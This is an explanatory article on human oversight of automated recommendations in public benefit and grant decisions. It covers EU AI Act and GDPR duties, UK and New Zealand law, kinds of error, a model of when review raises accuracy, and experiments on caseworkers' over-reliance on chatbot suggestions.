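# Human oversight of automated recommendations in public benefit and grant decisions

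## The tools, the officials and the legal duty to review

Human oversight of automated recommendations is an arrangement in which software assesses an application to a public agency and a public employee has the final say. Agencies use it for unemployment and sickness benefits, social housing, childcare subsidies and many kinds of grant. The official is the employee who takes or signs the decision, and an automated recommendation is anything the software gives the official beforehand, such as a score, category, warning flag, summary or suggested answer. Lawmakers rely on this arrangement because software makes mistakes, and a mistake about a benefit can leave a person without rent money. Oversight protects applicants only if the official can tell a wrong recommendation from a right one. Whether officials can do this is an empirical question, and the answer may depend on the error, the official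 and the screen design.

### One application, from form to decision

Mrs Doran, an invented applicant, is a widow of 68 who owns and lives in a house built in 1962 with no wall insulation. She applies to a regional energy agency for a €6,000 grant. The programme has four conditions: the applicant owns the home and lives in it, the home's energy certificate is in band E or worse, a registered installer has quoted for the work, and household income is below €24,000 a year. Income means the figure on the latest tax statement, unless the household has changed since then, in which case the agency must use current income. Mrs Doran's tax statement shows €27,400 because it includes the pension of her husband, who died in March. She now lives on €16,900 a year.

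She fills in the form online. The income field has room for only one number, so she enters 27,400 from the tax statement, following the help text, and attaches a letter about her husband's death. Document-reading software finds the same number on the scanned statement and records a match. A rule engine compares 27,400 with 24,000 and records a failed condition. A statistical model estimates the chance that the claim is irregular at 0.12, and a yellow flag appears on the file because the agency looks more closely at claims above 0.10. Another program puts the household in the "standard" group for the waiting list, below "priority". Last, a large language model (LLM), which is software trained on text and able to summarise documents and answer questions, condenses the attachments into four lines. The fourth is "applicant encloses a personal letter".

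One screen shows the official a checklist with three green lines and one red, the flag, the group, the summary, and a recommendation to refuse. The letter is the fifth attachment, one click away. If the official confirms the recommendation, the software sends a refusal it has already drafted. To decide otherwise, the official has to pick a reason from a menu and type a justification. At the end of the week, a team leader signs a list of forty decisions showing names, amounts and outcomes.

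Mrs Doran qualifies for the grant. The number on the screen matches the document and the arithmetic is correct, yet the recommendation is wrong.

### What the software puts out

A rule engine applies conditions that people wrote in advance. Its output is a pass, a fail or an amount, and anyone with the rulebook and the facts can work out the same result by hand. The result is wrong when a fact is wrong or when the programmers left out part of the rules. In Mrs Doran's case, they left out the exception for changed households.

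Nobody can reproduce a risk score by applying a rulebook. A model trained on past files weights features of the application and converts their sum into an estimate of how likely some event is, such as an irregular claim or a debt. If the estimates are accurate on average, about twelve in a hundred files with Mrs Doran's score of 0.12 contain an irregularity and the other eighty-eight do not, so a flag on an honest applicant does not mean the model has malfunctioned. To find out whether a particular flag points to an irregularity, the official has to look for separate signs of one in the file.

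Profiling sorts people into categories that each receive different treatment. Employment services, for example, group jobseekers by their expected difficulty in finding work and give each group a different level of help. The official usually sees only the category and not the score behind it, so cannot tell when a household labelled "standard" missed "priority" by one point.

Document checks that pre-fill a checklist look the least like advice. The software reads scanned papers, extracts dates, names and sums, and ticks boxes, and the official receives the result as a set of facts. The official can open the document to check whether the software copied a figure correctly, but that would not have revealed the problem in Mrs Doran's case, where the form and the statement both showed the same outdated income.

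An LLM produces prose, either a summary of the attachments or an answer to a question such as whether an income of €27,400 rules out a grant. An official can't tell from a summary alone what it omits. If the summary mentions only "a personal letter", the official has to read the letter to learn that it reported a death, and the summary was meant to save that reading.

Agencies chain these tools together, as in the example, so the official often judges the last output and sees little of the earlier steps.

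### Who the officials are

Three people besides the applicant might handle this file. A caseworker at a charity could help Mrs Doran with the form, which is advice and binds nobody. The agency's caseworker opens the file, weighs it and chooses an outcome, which is deciding in the ordinary sense. The team leader signs off, and in many agencies that signature gives the decision legal effect. The claim that "a human took the decision" can therefore be true even if that person saw only a name and an amount in a list of forty.

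Most officials are non-specialists, which can mean either of two things. The official may have no training in statistics or machine learning, or may lack specialist knowledge of the programme's own rules, as a temporary worker, a contractor or an employee recently moved from parking permits might. Mrs Doran needs an official who knows the exception for changed households, and statistical training would not help with her case. That training would be more useful if the risk model gave inflated scores to everyone whose household had recently shrunk. No single file would show that pattern, so an expert in the grant rules could review a year of cases without noticing it.

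### Following, overriding and automation bias

An override is a decision that departs from the automated recommendation. The official overrides correctly if she opens the letter, applies the exception and awards the grant. If she confirms the refusal, she has followed wrong advice, which is over-reliance, and the result is a wrongful denial, the refusal of an applicant who qualifies. If Mr Doran were alive and the income of €27,400 were current, the recommendation to refuse would be right. An official who awarded the grant anyway, perhaps because the house was plainly cold, would show under-reliance, and the result would be a wrongful award, a payment to someone who does not qualify.

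Automation bias is the tendency to give a machine's advice more weight than the evidence for it warrants. A single wrong refusal does not prove it, because an official without any software might also have looked at the tax statement, missed the letter and refused Mrs Doran. Showing automation bias requires comparing decisions on similar files, either with and without the recommendation or with right and wrong recommendations, to see whether the advice leads officials to conclusions they would not otherwise have reached.

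Agencies often have only the override rate, the share of recommendations that officials reject, which is by itself a poor measure of how well officials catch errors. Suppose that software makes 100 recommendations to grant or refuse, of which 10 are wrong. Officials override 10 recommendations, as many as were wrong, but only 4 of those overrides correct errors, and the other 6 reverse right recommendations. The agency then makes 12 wrong decisions, 6 from errors the officials missed and 6 from their mistaken overrides, compared with 10 if they had accepted every recommendation.

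### What European Union law requires

The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act), in force since August 2024, requires human oversight of systems that it classes as high-risk. Under point 5(a) of Annex III, these include systems that public authorities, or others on their behalf, use to evaluate people's eligibility for essential public assistance benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them.

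The European Commission's *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026) do not name insulation grants as essential benefits. They do list housing benefits and benefits that give access to energy, and they describe the typical recipient as dependent on the benefit and in a vulnerable position towards the authority. A grant for low-income households fits that description fairly well. The same support given as tax remission would fall outside, since the draft explicitly excludes it. The Commission's online examples, *Essential Services*, also leave out systems that assess companies' claims for reimbursement of costs. A scheme that reimburses Mrs Doran's installer might thus escape the duties even though it funds the same insulation, provided the software does not also assess her own eligibility.

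Whether the Act applies depends on the tool as well as the benefit. The Act defines an AI system as one that infers from its input how to generate outputs, and the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) state that not every automated decision-making system meets this definition. A summary by the law firm Orrick, *EU Commission Clarifies Definition of AI Systems* (2025), cites Recital 12, which excludes systems that only execute rules defined by people. The Commission's draft applies to the five kinds of tool roughly as follows.

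| Tool | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|
| Rule engine written by people | Outside the Act |
| Risk score or flag | High-risk, even if a case handler investigates every flag |
| Category that sets priority | High-risk; no exemption where the system profiles people |
| Document check | Exempt if it only extracts and organises data, unless it forms part of a larger system that influences the decision |
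| LLM summary | Exempt if the case handler must review the source material before deciding |
| LLM answer to a legal question about the case | High-risk |

These exemptions come from Article 6(3), which applies if a listed system performs a narrow procedural task, does preparatory work for an assessment, improves work that a person has already completed, or detects deviations from earlier decisions without replacing the human assessment. The provider (the company or body that develops the system) judges for itself whether an exemption applies. Adding a person to the process is not enough to qualify. The European Commission writes that human involvement does not affect whether a use is high-risk, though it may help to show that a task is only preparatory.

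The exemption in the row on summaries depends on officials reading the originals. The European Commission gives the example of software that summarises medical reports for a case handler, and treats it as exempt because the case handler must review the relevant information in the reports before making a decision. If officials stop reading the reports because the summaries are usually good and the queue is long, the reason for the exemption disappears, but the tool remains outside the oversight rules. An agency that relied on this exemption for Mrs Doran's file would need some evidence that officials open the attachments, including the fifth.

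For systems that stay in the high-risk class, Article 14 sets out what a reviewer must be able to do. The consolidated text of July 2026, on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, requires providers to supply the system in such a way that the people who oversee it can, as far as is appropriate and proportionate:

- understand its capacities and limitations and monitor it for anomalies and unexpected performance;
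- remain aware of automation bias, which the Act mentions by name;
- interpret its output correctly;
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene in its operation or stop it.

Mrs Doran's official had much of this. She had an override button, but neither that nor a banner warning against relying too much on the software would have given her a reason to open the letter. Article 14 requires that reviewers be able to notice and correct errors, but it doesn't set a share of errors they must catch. It also doesn't require a second reviewer for benefit refusals, as it does for remote biometric identification, where at least two people must verify a match before anyone acts on it, with exceptions for policing and border control.

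In *Automation bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) examine the Act's clause on bias and find that the Act's focus on providers does not deal adequately with design and context as causes of the bias. The example supports this finding, since the agency, rather than the provider, chose a single income field, a menu of reasons for every override and a weekly list of forty names. A provider may never see any of these.

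Article 26 applies to agencies as deployers, the organisations that use a system. According to the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people who have the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The article sets no syllabus, minimum hours or test, and it leaves deployers free to organise their own resources. It does not specify whether "competence" means knowing the software or knowing the grant rules. A deployer that controls the input data must ensure that they are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's purpose. It must keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would let an agency count its overrides and sample them. It must suspend the system if it has reason to think that normal use presents a risk as defined in the Act. It must also tell applicants that a high-risk system is assisting in decisions about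 them.

It remains unclear how a regulator would check any of this. The position paper *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to costly empirical trials of whether oversight works. A checklist would record that the official had a manual and an override button, while a trial would give her files like Mrs Doran's and count the refusals. Technical standards might eventually settle the choice, but European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, reports that only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, has appeared. The rest are still in development.

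According to the same timeline, the rules for Annex III systems were due to apply from August 2026, but an amending regulation, the Digital Omnibus on AI, moved the date to 2 December 2027. The European Commission says public authorities have until 2 August 2030 to bring systems they already use into line. The Commission's guidelines are still a draft, and even the final version will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively.

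Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since 2018, gives people a right not to be subject to decisions that rest solely on automated processing, including profiling, and that have legal or similarly significant effects on them. It makes exceptions for contracts, for explicit consent and for decisions that EU or national law authorises with suitable safeguards. An agency that wants to automate grant decisions would normally need the last of these. The article applies whether or not a tool meets the AI Act's definition of an AI system, so it would cover a rule engine that refused Mrs Doran by itself as well as a neural network that did the same.

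Whether Article 22 applies depends largely on the word "solely". In guidelines from 2018, the EU's data protection authorities said that a token gesture does not count as human involvement. The reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and should consider all the relevant data. On that reading, Article 22 still applies when an official confirms forty refusals without opening an attachment. The Court of Justice has since ruled on when a score counts as the decision itself. An agency might satisfy Articles 14 and 26 of the AI Act with a well-documented system and a trained official, and still breach Article 22 because the official approved whatever the system recommended.

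### The United Kingdom and New Zealand

The United Kingdom kept the GDPR after leaving the EU, then rewrote this part of it in the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. A decision now counts as solely automated if it involves no "meaningful human involvement", and anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far profiling produced the decision. This is roughly how the European authorities had already interpreted "solely". But while the EU prohibits significant automated decisions, with exceptions, the UK generally allows them if people are told about them, can make representations, can obtain human intervention and can contest the outcome. Stricter limits remain for sensitive data such as health records. Those limits could apply to a grant scheme that gave priority to applicants with lung disease, but would not apply to one that looked only at income and energy certificates.

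New Zealand has gone further towards making decisions without an official. The Ministry of Social Development's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026), a disclosure statement prepared for Parliament, defines an automated decision as one made without substantial human involvement. Earlier law allowed such decisions only for particular purposes. The bill gave the ministry a general power to approve automated systems, subject to safeguards, for any decision under provisions specified in the legislation. In regular benefit reviews, software may continue a payment when the client confirms that the ministry's information is correct, and may suspend it when the client does not reply in time.

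Staff must look first when a client has declared no change in income, accommodation costs or disability costs for three years, or when someone who receives only supplementary assistance declares no income. These rules in the bill are meant to identify in advance which files need a person, by picking out answers that might conceal a change. Both would miss a client who confirms an outdated figure in the first year, much as Mrs Doran did when she copied her tax statement. If the ministry cannot remove or sufficiently reduce unintended bias in an automated process, its standard requires it to restore substantial human involvement.

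The Privacy Commissioner's office supported the wider safeguards but, according to the Ministry of Social Development, remained concerned about the general power. Crimp, in *Govt pushing law change to allow AI to make benefit decisions*, reported for the broadcaster RNZ that Parliament debated the bill under urgency, which skips the committee stage where the public can comment. The bill received royal assent on 4 June 2026, according to New Zealand Parliament's *Social Security (Modernisation) Amendment Bill* (2026). The ministry told RNZ that the changes would not involve generative AI such as ChatGPT, according to 1News' *Govt lauds new law allowing AI to make benefit decisions* (2026). Work and Income, the country's benefits service, describes automating more "rules-based" processes from 1 July 2026 in *Modernising our processes*. In the EU, rules-based software of this kind might well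 fall outside the AI Act, and Article 22 of the GDPR would apply instead.

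## Kinds of error and what it takes to spot them

New Zealand's rules determine in advance which files staff must look at. Whether staff then find a mistake depends partly on the kind of mistake. They can check a misread number against the source document in the same file. But if a risk model scores one district too harshly, it produces thousands of files that each look normal.

### Where an error shows

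A data error is a wrong, missing, outdated or mismatched fact in one applicant's file. A distortion is a systematic error across many files, caused by how people built the tool or what they trained it on. The table gives an example of each common error from the insulation programme Mrs Doran applied to.

| Error | Example | Where it shows |
|---|---|---|
| Mistyped or misread value | The scanner reads €23,900 as €28,900 | In the file, next to the original document |
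| Record matched to the wrong person | The software attaches another Mrs Doran's tax record | The file may look odd, but only outside information settles it |
| Outdated or missing data | The tax statement includes a dead husband's pension | In the file if the applicant mentions the change, otherwise only outside it |
| Proxy that stands in badly for need | Low gas use counts as a sign of a warm house | In figures over many files, compared with an outside measure |
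| Training data that repeat past decisions | Inspectors used to check one district more than others | In figures over many files |
| Badly set threshold | The software flags every claim with a score above 0.10 | In figures over many files |
| LLM summary that omits or invents a fact | "Applicant encloses a personal letter" | In the file, once someone opens the attachments |

A misread value is easy to catch if somebody compares the field with the document. Without that comparison, the official can only judge whether the value is plausible. She might check an income of €76,900 because it looks odd for a pensioner, but €28,900 looks ordinary. If the true figure is €23,900, the applicant loses a grant despite qualifying for it.

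Mismatched records can look odd too. Suppose the software finds tax records by surname and year of birth, and attaches the record of another Mrs Doran, who works at a bakery. The official may wonder why a widow of 68 is earning wages there, but it is possible at that age, so the official needs a tax number or a phone call to be sure.

Outdated data are harder to notice because the documents can all agree. In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which supervises data protection in the EU's own institutions, recommends that an automated welfare system alert an official when a case doesn't fit the criteria, for example when income records conflict with declared income or when hardship is undocumented. A check for conflicting income would have missed Mrs Doran's case. Without her letter, the official would have needed to ask her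 whether anything had changed since the tax year. The EDPS also warns that a system may proceed despite high uncertainty if nobody has built in a way to pass the case to a person. The absence of an alert is therefore weak evidence that a file is simple.

A proxy is a measure used in place of something the agency cannot easily measure. Australia's Robodebt scheme, for example, used average income in place of what people had earned in a particular fortnight. If the waiting-list program treats low gas use as a sign of a warm house, it will give low priority to people who cannot afford heating, even though the gas figure in each file is correct. An official who has visited the house may notice the problem in that case, but to find out how many households the program has misplaced, the agency would have to measure indoor temperatures and compare them with the categories.

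Training data produce errors when they record what officials did but are used as a record of what applicants did. For example, suppose two districts each have 1,000 claims, of which 50 are irregular. Inspectors check 400 randomly chosen claims in the first district and 100 in the second, and find 20 and 5 irregularities respectively. A model that counts unchecked claims as clean learns that claims from the first district are four times as risky. An official who opens a flagged file from that district cannot tell that its score is inflated. An analyst can detect the error by dividing the number of irregularities by the number of checks in each district, which gives 5% in both.

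The rules set some thresholds, while others are a matter of judgment. If a programmer enters the income limit as €22,000 when the rules set it at €24,000, an official who knows the rules can spot the mistake in the first file with an income of €23,000. The rules give no correct value for the 0.10 threshold for risk flags. Suppose it flags 300 of 1,000 claims and staff find 30 irregular ones, whereas a threshold of 0.20 would flag 100 claims and find 20. The lower threshold finds 10 more irregular claims but requires 200 more checks, 190 of them on honest applicants who have to wait. Whoever sets the agency's budget and service targets has to decide whether this is worthwhile, since an official can't judge it from one flag.

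In an LLM summary, invented details are easier to check than omissions. If the summary mentions a second pension, the official can look for it in the documents, and a link to the page would make this quick, but she has nothing to look up when the summary leaves something out. One wrong summary is a data error, while a regular pattern, such as reducing letters about deaths to "personal letter", is a distortion. Checking a few hundred summaries against their sources would reveal such a pattern.

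Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, divide oversight into layers that fit these differences. In the real-time layer, a person corrects single outputs before they do harm. In the systemic layer, people monitor results over days or weeks and change the tool, the task or the organisation. A compliance layer enforces legal and contractual duties. Most officials who decide applications work in the real-time layer. They can correct a misread income, but if they suspect a problem in one district, they would have to report it to someone with access to the totals.

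Software can show officials some information about patterns. *Software Doping Analysis for Human Oversight* (2023) describes a monitor that highlights potentially unfair outputs so that users know to check them. The monitor could help with distortions its designers anticipated, but the official still has to judge whether a highlighted output is wrong. Another approach is to involve people earlier, because a bad proxy is easier to remove at the design stage than to correct file by file. In *Rethinking the Loop* (2025), a US nonprofit's report on public benefits, Quay-de la Vallee and De Liban call for human decisions at every stage from design to deployment, according to a summary by Digital Government Hub.

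### When review raises accuracy

An official who can spot some errors may still make the agency's decisions worse, because she will sometimes overturn a recommendation that was right. Let *a* be the tool's accuracy (the share of its recommendations that are right), *d* the share of wrong recommendations that the official corrects, and *f* the share of right recommendations that she overturns.

The tool is right in a share *a* of cases, and the official leaves a share 1 − *f* of these alone. It is wrong in a share 1 − *a*, and she repairs a share *d* of those. Adding the two gives:

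final accuracy = *a*(1 − *f*) + (1 − *a*)*d*

Without review, the tool's accuracy would be *a*. Review therefore raises accuracy only if the official corrects more wrong decisions than she introduces, that is, if (1 − *a*)*d* > *af*.

If *a* = 0.90, *d* = 0.40 and *f* = 0.05, the tool gets 900 of 1,000 applications right and 100 wrong. The official corrects 40 of the 100 wrong recommendations but overturns 45 of the 900 right ones, which leaves 855 + 40 = 895 right decisions. The agency would have made five more right decisions by accepting every recommendation, even though the official left 95% of the right ones alone. These values are illustrative, though experimenters have measured how often people catch wrong advice.

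The same official would be a great help with a worse tool and a hindrance with a better one:

| Tool's accuracy | Right decisions, tool alone | Errors repaired | Right recommendations spoiled | Right decisions after review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70 | 700 | 120 | 35 | 785 |
| 0.90 | 900 | 40 | 45 | 895 |
| 0.98 | 980 | 8 | 49 | 939 |

For review to break even, *d* must be *a*/(1 − *a*) times as large as *f*. The ratio is 9 for a tool that is right in 90% of cases and 49 for one that is right in 98%. An agency that improves its software but leaves the review process unchanged could therefore turn a useful check into a harmful one.

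Telling the official to be more suspicious doesn't necessarily help. Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how people tell a real signal from noise. The theory distinguishes the hit rate, *d*, from the false-alarm rate, *f*. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024) apply it to the detection of inaccurate and unfair outputs in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*. An official who lowers her standard of evidence will usually raise both *d* and *f*. To raise *d* without raising *f*, she needs better evidence about which recommendations are wrong.

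If the official ignores the recommendation and decides every application herself, getting 85% right whether or not the tool was right, then *d* is 0.85 and *f* is 0.15 for a yes-or-no decision. Final accuracy is 0.90 × 0.85 + 0.10 × 0.85 = 0.85, the same as without the tool. Because the tool is right more often than she is, she can improve on it only by overriding it selectively, in cases where she has information that it lacked or used badly, such as Mrs Doran's letter.

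The formula uses averages, which can hide a limit on how many errors the official can catch. Suppose that 50 of the 100 wrong recommendations come from data errors visible in the file, and she catches 35 of them. The other 50 come from distortions, and she catches 5 of those by luck. Her *d* is 0.40. With perfect attention to every document, she would catch all 50 visible errors and perhaps the same 5 others, so *d* could not rise above 0.55, and someone else would have to deal with the remaining 45 errors.

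Averages can also hide a way to get more decisions right. If 60 of the 100 errors are in 200 complicated files, the tool's accuracy on those files is only 0.70. An official who reviewed only those files, with *d* and *f* as before, would repair 24 decisions and spoil 7, leaving 917 right decisions in total. This calculation assumes that the agency knows which files are complicated, and a rule that selected files with conflicting incomes would have missed Mrs Doran's.

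### When one kind of mistake matters more

Counting right decisions treats a wrongful denial and a wrongful award as equally bad. Most people would probably think refusing insulation to a poor widow is worse than paying to insulate a household slightly over the income limit. If so, the comparison of 895 right decisions with 900 isn't enough to decide whether to keep the official.

Suppose the tool's 100 errors are 70 wrongful denials and 30 wrongful awards. A lenient official corrects 35 of the denials and 5 of the awards, but also overturns 45 correct recommendations, of which 40 are denials and 5 are awards. A strict official corrects 12 wrongful denials and 28 wrongful awards, but overturns 40 correct awards and 5 correct denials. Both have *d* = 0.40 and *f* = 0.05, and both end with 105 errors. In the last column of the table, each wrongful denial counts as three errors.

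| | Wrongful denials | Wrongful awards | All errors | Weighted errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool alone | 70 | 30 | 100 | 240 |
| Tool with lenient official | 40 | 65 | 105 | 185 |
| Tool with strict official | 98 | 7 | 105 | 301 |

With these weights, the lenient official clearly improves on the tool's results, and the strict one makes them much worse. The lenient official does better once a wrongful denial counts for more than about 1.2 wrongful awards. An agency that measured only *d* and *f* could not tell which of the two it employed.

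The right weight is a political choice, and it depends on the programme. If the grant has a fixed budget, a wrongful award of €6,000 may leave a qualifying household further down the waiting list with nothing, which brings the harm of the two mistakes closer together. Appeals reduce the harm of wrongful denials because some applicants challenge them, whereas hardly anyone challenges a grant they should not have received. But an applicant like Mrs Doran, who sees that the refusal quotes her income correctly, might not realise that she has grounds for an appeal.

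The EDPS defines meaningful oversight as active involvement that improves the quality of a system's decisions. Neither official meets that definition by a simple count of correct decisions, but the lenient one does if wrongful denials are weighted more heavily. An agency that claims its oversight is meaningful therefore has to say what it counts as an improvement.

### What the official has to know

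The errors in the first table and the condition for useful review suggest five things that an official needs to know:

- the programme's rules, including exceptions that the programmers may have left out;
- where each input came from, such as the applicant's form, a tax register, a scan or another program, and what date it refers to;
- which facts never reach the tool, such as the contents of a letter or what a home visitor saw;
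- the tool's typical errors, so that she knows where to look first;
- how often it is wrong, preferably for the kind of file in front of her.

Mrs Doran's official needed the first three. She had to know the exception for changed households, the period the tax statement covered, and that the rule engine had no access to the letter. Knowing that the tool often went wrong after a death or divorce would have given her a reason to open the fifth attachment.

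EU law gives little help with the second item. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) notes that Article 14(4) of the AI Act covers the correct interpretation of a system's output but doesn't mention its input, although understanding the input can be equally crucial. A provider could explain very well what "failed condition" means without explaining where the income figure comes from.

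The tool's error rate affects how much an official should trust her own doubts. With the values used above, 40 of her 85 overrides are right, slightly less than half. Suppose the tool is right in only 40% of cases for applicants whose household recently changed. If her *d* and *f* stay the same, about 92% of her overrides in that group will be right. Seeing an overall accuracy of 90% on the login screen might discourage her from overriding the tool in the files where she should.

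Officials can't easily learn these rates from experience. An official who wrongly refuses someone never learns of the mistake if that person doesn't appeal. Somebody has to decide a sample of files again with full information and tell the official the results. Gaube and colleagues list feedback on past outcomes among the things that help overseers interpret what they see.

None of this requires knowing how a model works internally. An official can learn that a summariser drops bad news from letters without knowing what a neural network is. Some statistical knowledge helps her interpret a risk score correctly, but she still does not need to know how the model produced it.

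Technical knowledge matters more for the people who look for distortions. The analyst who compared the two districts had to know that the model treated unchecked claims as clean. Gaube and colleagues believe that oversight increasingly requires AI-specific technical skills, but they would have developers monitor technical functions and subject experts judge outputs. An agency that trained every official in machine learning but had nobody examining the totals would miss most of the distortions in the table.

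### Four conditions for effective oversight

An official who knows all this could still be unable or unwilling to act on it. Sterz and colleagues treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight, and conclude that a person is effective at it if and only if she has causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions.

An overseer has causal power if she can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. Mrs Doran's official has it, because she can override the refusal. The team leader has less, because the refusals have already gone out by the time the weekly list arrives. Sterz and colleagues use the term "pseudo-option" for a control that only seems to change anything.

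Epistemic access means that an official knows enough about the situation in which she decides, though not everything. Gaube and colleagues' account of monitoring helps divide this into steps: the relevant information has to be available, and the official has to notice it and interpret it correctly. Mrs Doran's letter was available but easy to miss. An official who did open it might have felt sorry for Mrs Doran and still refused her, not knowing that a death changes which income counts.

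An official has self-control if she can choose any of the options open to her and carry it out. Exhaustion undermines self-control, and so does work dull enough to make a normal person's mind wander. She has fitting intentions if she wants to reduce risks while giving proper consideration to other interests. She lacks them if she cares only about clearing forty files by Friday, or if she uses overrides to favour applicants of her own ethnic group.

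Sterz and colleagues then list sixteen factors that help or hinder these conditions, among them expertise in the subject, training, time pressure and job design. They argue that accountability can make someone look more carefully, because she expects to explain her decisions, or make her avoid overrides, because each one requires a report. Mrs Doran's agency discourages the overrides that oversight depends on by asking officials for a justification only when they override. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), which draws on workshops and research on work design, adds that motivating and satisfying work could make fitting intentions more likely, even if designers can't prevent bad ones.

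The four conditions are more useful for finding out why oversight fails than for predicting whether it will succeed, because "sufficient" knowledge means enough to achieve the purpose of the oversight. Judging whether the official's knowledge is sufficient therefore requires some evidence of how often she catches errors and how often she overturns correct recommendations. Sterz and colleagues say the vagueness is intentional because different settings need different levels of knowledge and power. They accept that linking particular factors to the conditions will take considerable empirical research.

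### Green's critique

In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised through October 2022), Ben Green of the University of Michigan doubts that such evidence would favour oversight. He surveyed 41 policies that limit fully automated decisions or call for human discretion or involvement, and found two flaws. First, people are generally unable to do what the policies require, and explanations of the software's output don't reliably help. Second, because the policies are based on the assumption that people can do it, they make it easier for agencies to justify tools with serious faults.

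An agency might hesitate to let a model with a known bias decide on benefits, but if an official has the final say, the agency can call the model's output mere advice and go ahead. The official follows most of the advice, including the bad advice, and when the harm becomes public, the vendor and the agency can say that the official made the decision. On this view, weak oversight may be worse than none, because it helps agencies adopt tools that would otherwise have met more resistance. Part of the problem is practical. *Green: Can having a human reviewer make algorithms fairer?* (Hindi, 2025) relays Green's remark to the *Financial Times* that overseers often have many cases to review on a tight schedule.

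Green would replace human oversight with institutional oversight as the main way to regulate government algorithms. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and support any proposed human oversight with empirical evidence. The public would then review these justifications through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the tool only after approval. Policymakers have not clearly moved in this direction. *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop* (Spatola, 2026) describes human review as fast becoming the default safeguard for government AI in the United States, in both the White House's policy framework and state bills.

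Sterz and colleagues think it would be a mistake to dismiss human oversight before working out what makes it effective. They cite cases in which people spotted errors by automated systems, and they read the research as mixed. Green doesn't rule out human oversight, but he asks agencies to show that it works before they rely on it, so he and Sterz and colleagues disagree mainly about who should bear the burden of proof.

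Sterz and colleagues' own definition also supports his complaint about blame. They hold that a person is morally responsible for reducing a risk only if she has causal power, epistemic access and self-control. An official who had no practical way of learning that Mrs Doran's husband had died would lack epistemic access. She would not be morally responsible for the refusal, and an agency that blamed her would be blaming the wrong person.

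*Epistemic Deference to AI* (2025) defends the human role on different grounds. It argues that people should accept a demonstrably reliable system's recommendations by default, and override them when there is evidence that the system is mistaken or working outside its domain. Somebody has to recognise that evidence, which is a reason to keep a person involved even if the system is usually right, and even setting aside accountability and autonomy. The argument shows why a competent reviewer would be valuable, but it doesn't show that a particular agency has one, which was Green's point.

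A more practical objection to his proposal is that the evidence is expensive to collect. To measure *d*, an agency needs recommendations it knows are wrong. If a tool is right in 90% of cases, an expert would have to decide about 1,000 files again to find 100 errors. If officials had caught 40 of them, the true value of *d* could still plausibly be between 0.30 and 0.50, a range that includes the example's break-even point of 0.45. The agency could save effort by planting known errors in the workload, but they would have to resemble the tool's real errors. A small municipality could hardly afford this for every program it buys, but a national agency that refuses thousands of applications a month might find the expense modest compared with the money at stake.

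## Experiments on whether people notice wrong advice

Researchers who write the recommendations for an experiment know which ones are wrong, so they can measure how often people catch errors without having to decide many files again. They can also withhold advice from some participants to see how people answer without it. One such experiment, about food assistance, studied caseworkers at nonprofits.

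### The food-assistance trial

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues tested 125 caseworkers in Los Angeles between May and July 2025 (*LLMs in social services*, 2026). The caseworkers had four years of experience on average and help clients with the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, formerly food stamps), which gives low-income households in the United States money for food. Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about California's version of the programme, for example whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment. Each question had four or five answers, only one of them right, and appeared next to a card describing an invented client.

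The questions covered mistakes that auditors often find in real SNAP cases. An LLM drafted the questions, specialists in such audits revised them, and at least two specialists confirmed each answer. The researchers randomly assigned 31 caseworkers to work without help. The other 94 saw a suggestion with every question, and the suggestions appeared gradually, as if a chatbot were typing them. The researchers had prepared all the suggestions in advance, choosing the most helpful correct one for each question and, where they had one, the most plausible wrong one. They mixed these to create ten versions of the chatbot, with accuracy ranging from 53% (21 wrong suggestions in 45) to 100%.

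Caseworkers without suggestions answered 49% of the questions correctly, compared with the 20–25% expected from guessing. Those who saw suggestions from the least accurate chatbots (53–73%) scored 57%, so even a poor chatbot helped a little on average. The score rose to 73% with chatbots that were 80–93% accurate and to 76% with those that were 96–100% accurate.

To measure the effect of wrong suggestions, the researchers compared answers to the 35 questions that came with a wrong suggestion for at least some participants. The table shows the share of correct answers.

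| Questions | Wrong suggestion | No suggestion | Correct suggestion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 easy | 29.7% | 75.0% | 85.4% |
| 11 medium | 22.2% | 53.9% | 79.1% |
| 20 hard | 13.2% | 22.4% | 67.7% |
| All 35 | 18.5% | 38.0% | 72.9% |

The first row is the clearest evidence of over-reliance. Without suggestions, caseworkers got three-quarters of their answers to the easy questions right, so most must have known enough to reject a wrong suggestion. When the screen showed a wrong suggestion, fewer than a third of the answers were right.

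That result comes from only four questions. The researchers also sorted the questions by how well the unaided group had done on them, so questions that group got right by luck could have been classed as easy. The 75% figure may therefore be slightly too high. But luck is unlikely to explain a fall of 45 percentage points, and accuracy on the medium questions also fell, by 32 points.

The caseworkers also had little idea how accurate their chatbot was. There was almost no correlation (0.04) between its perceived and actual accuracy. They agreed with good and bad chatbots about equally often, and this did not change noticeably over the 45 questions. Experience made little difference to their scores. The best predictor of a high score was a belief that the chatbot was accurate, which makes sense because most of the chatbots were more accurate than the caseworkers, so trusting the suggestions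 helped even people who had no good reason to trust them.

### The underreliance plateau

The caseworkers scored 76%, but would have scored at least 96% if they had copied every suggestion from the best chatbots. Their accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was about 80% accurate, then began to level off. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau". It was most pronounced on medium and hard questions. Even when the chatbot was always right, caseworkers answered only 65% of the hard questions correctly.

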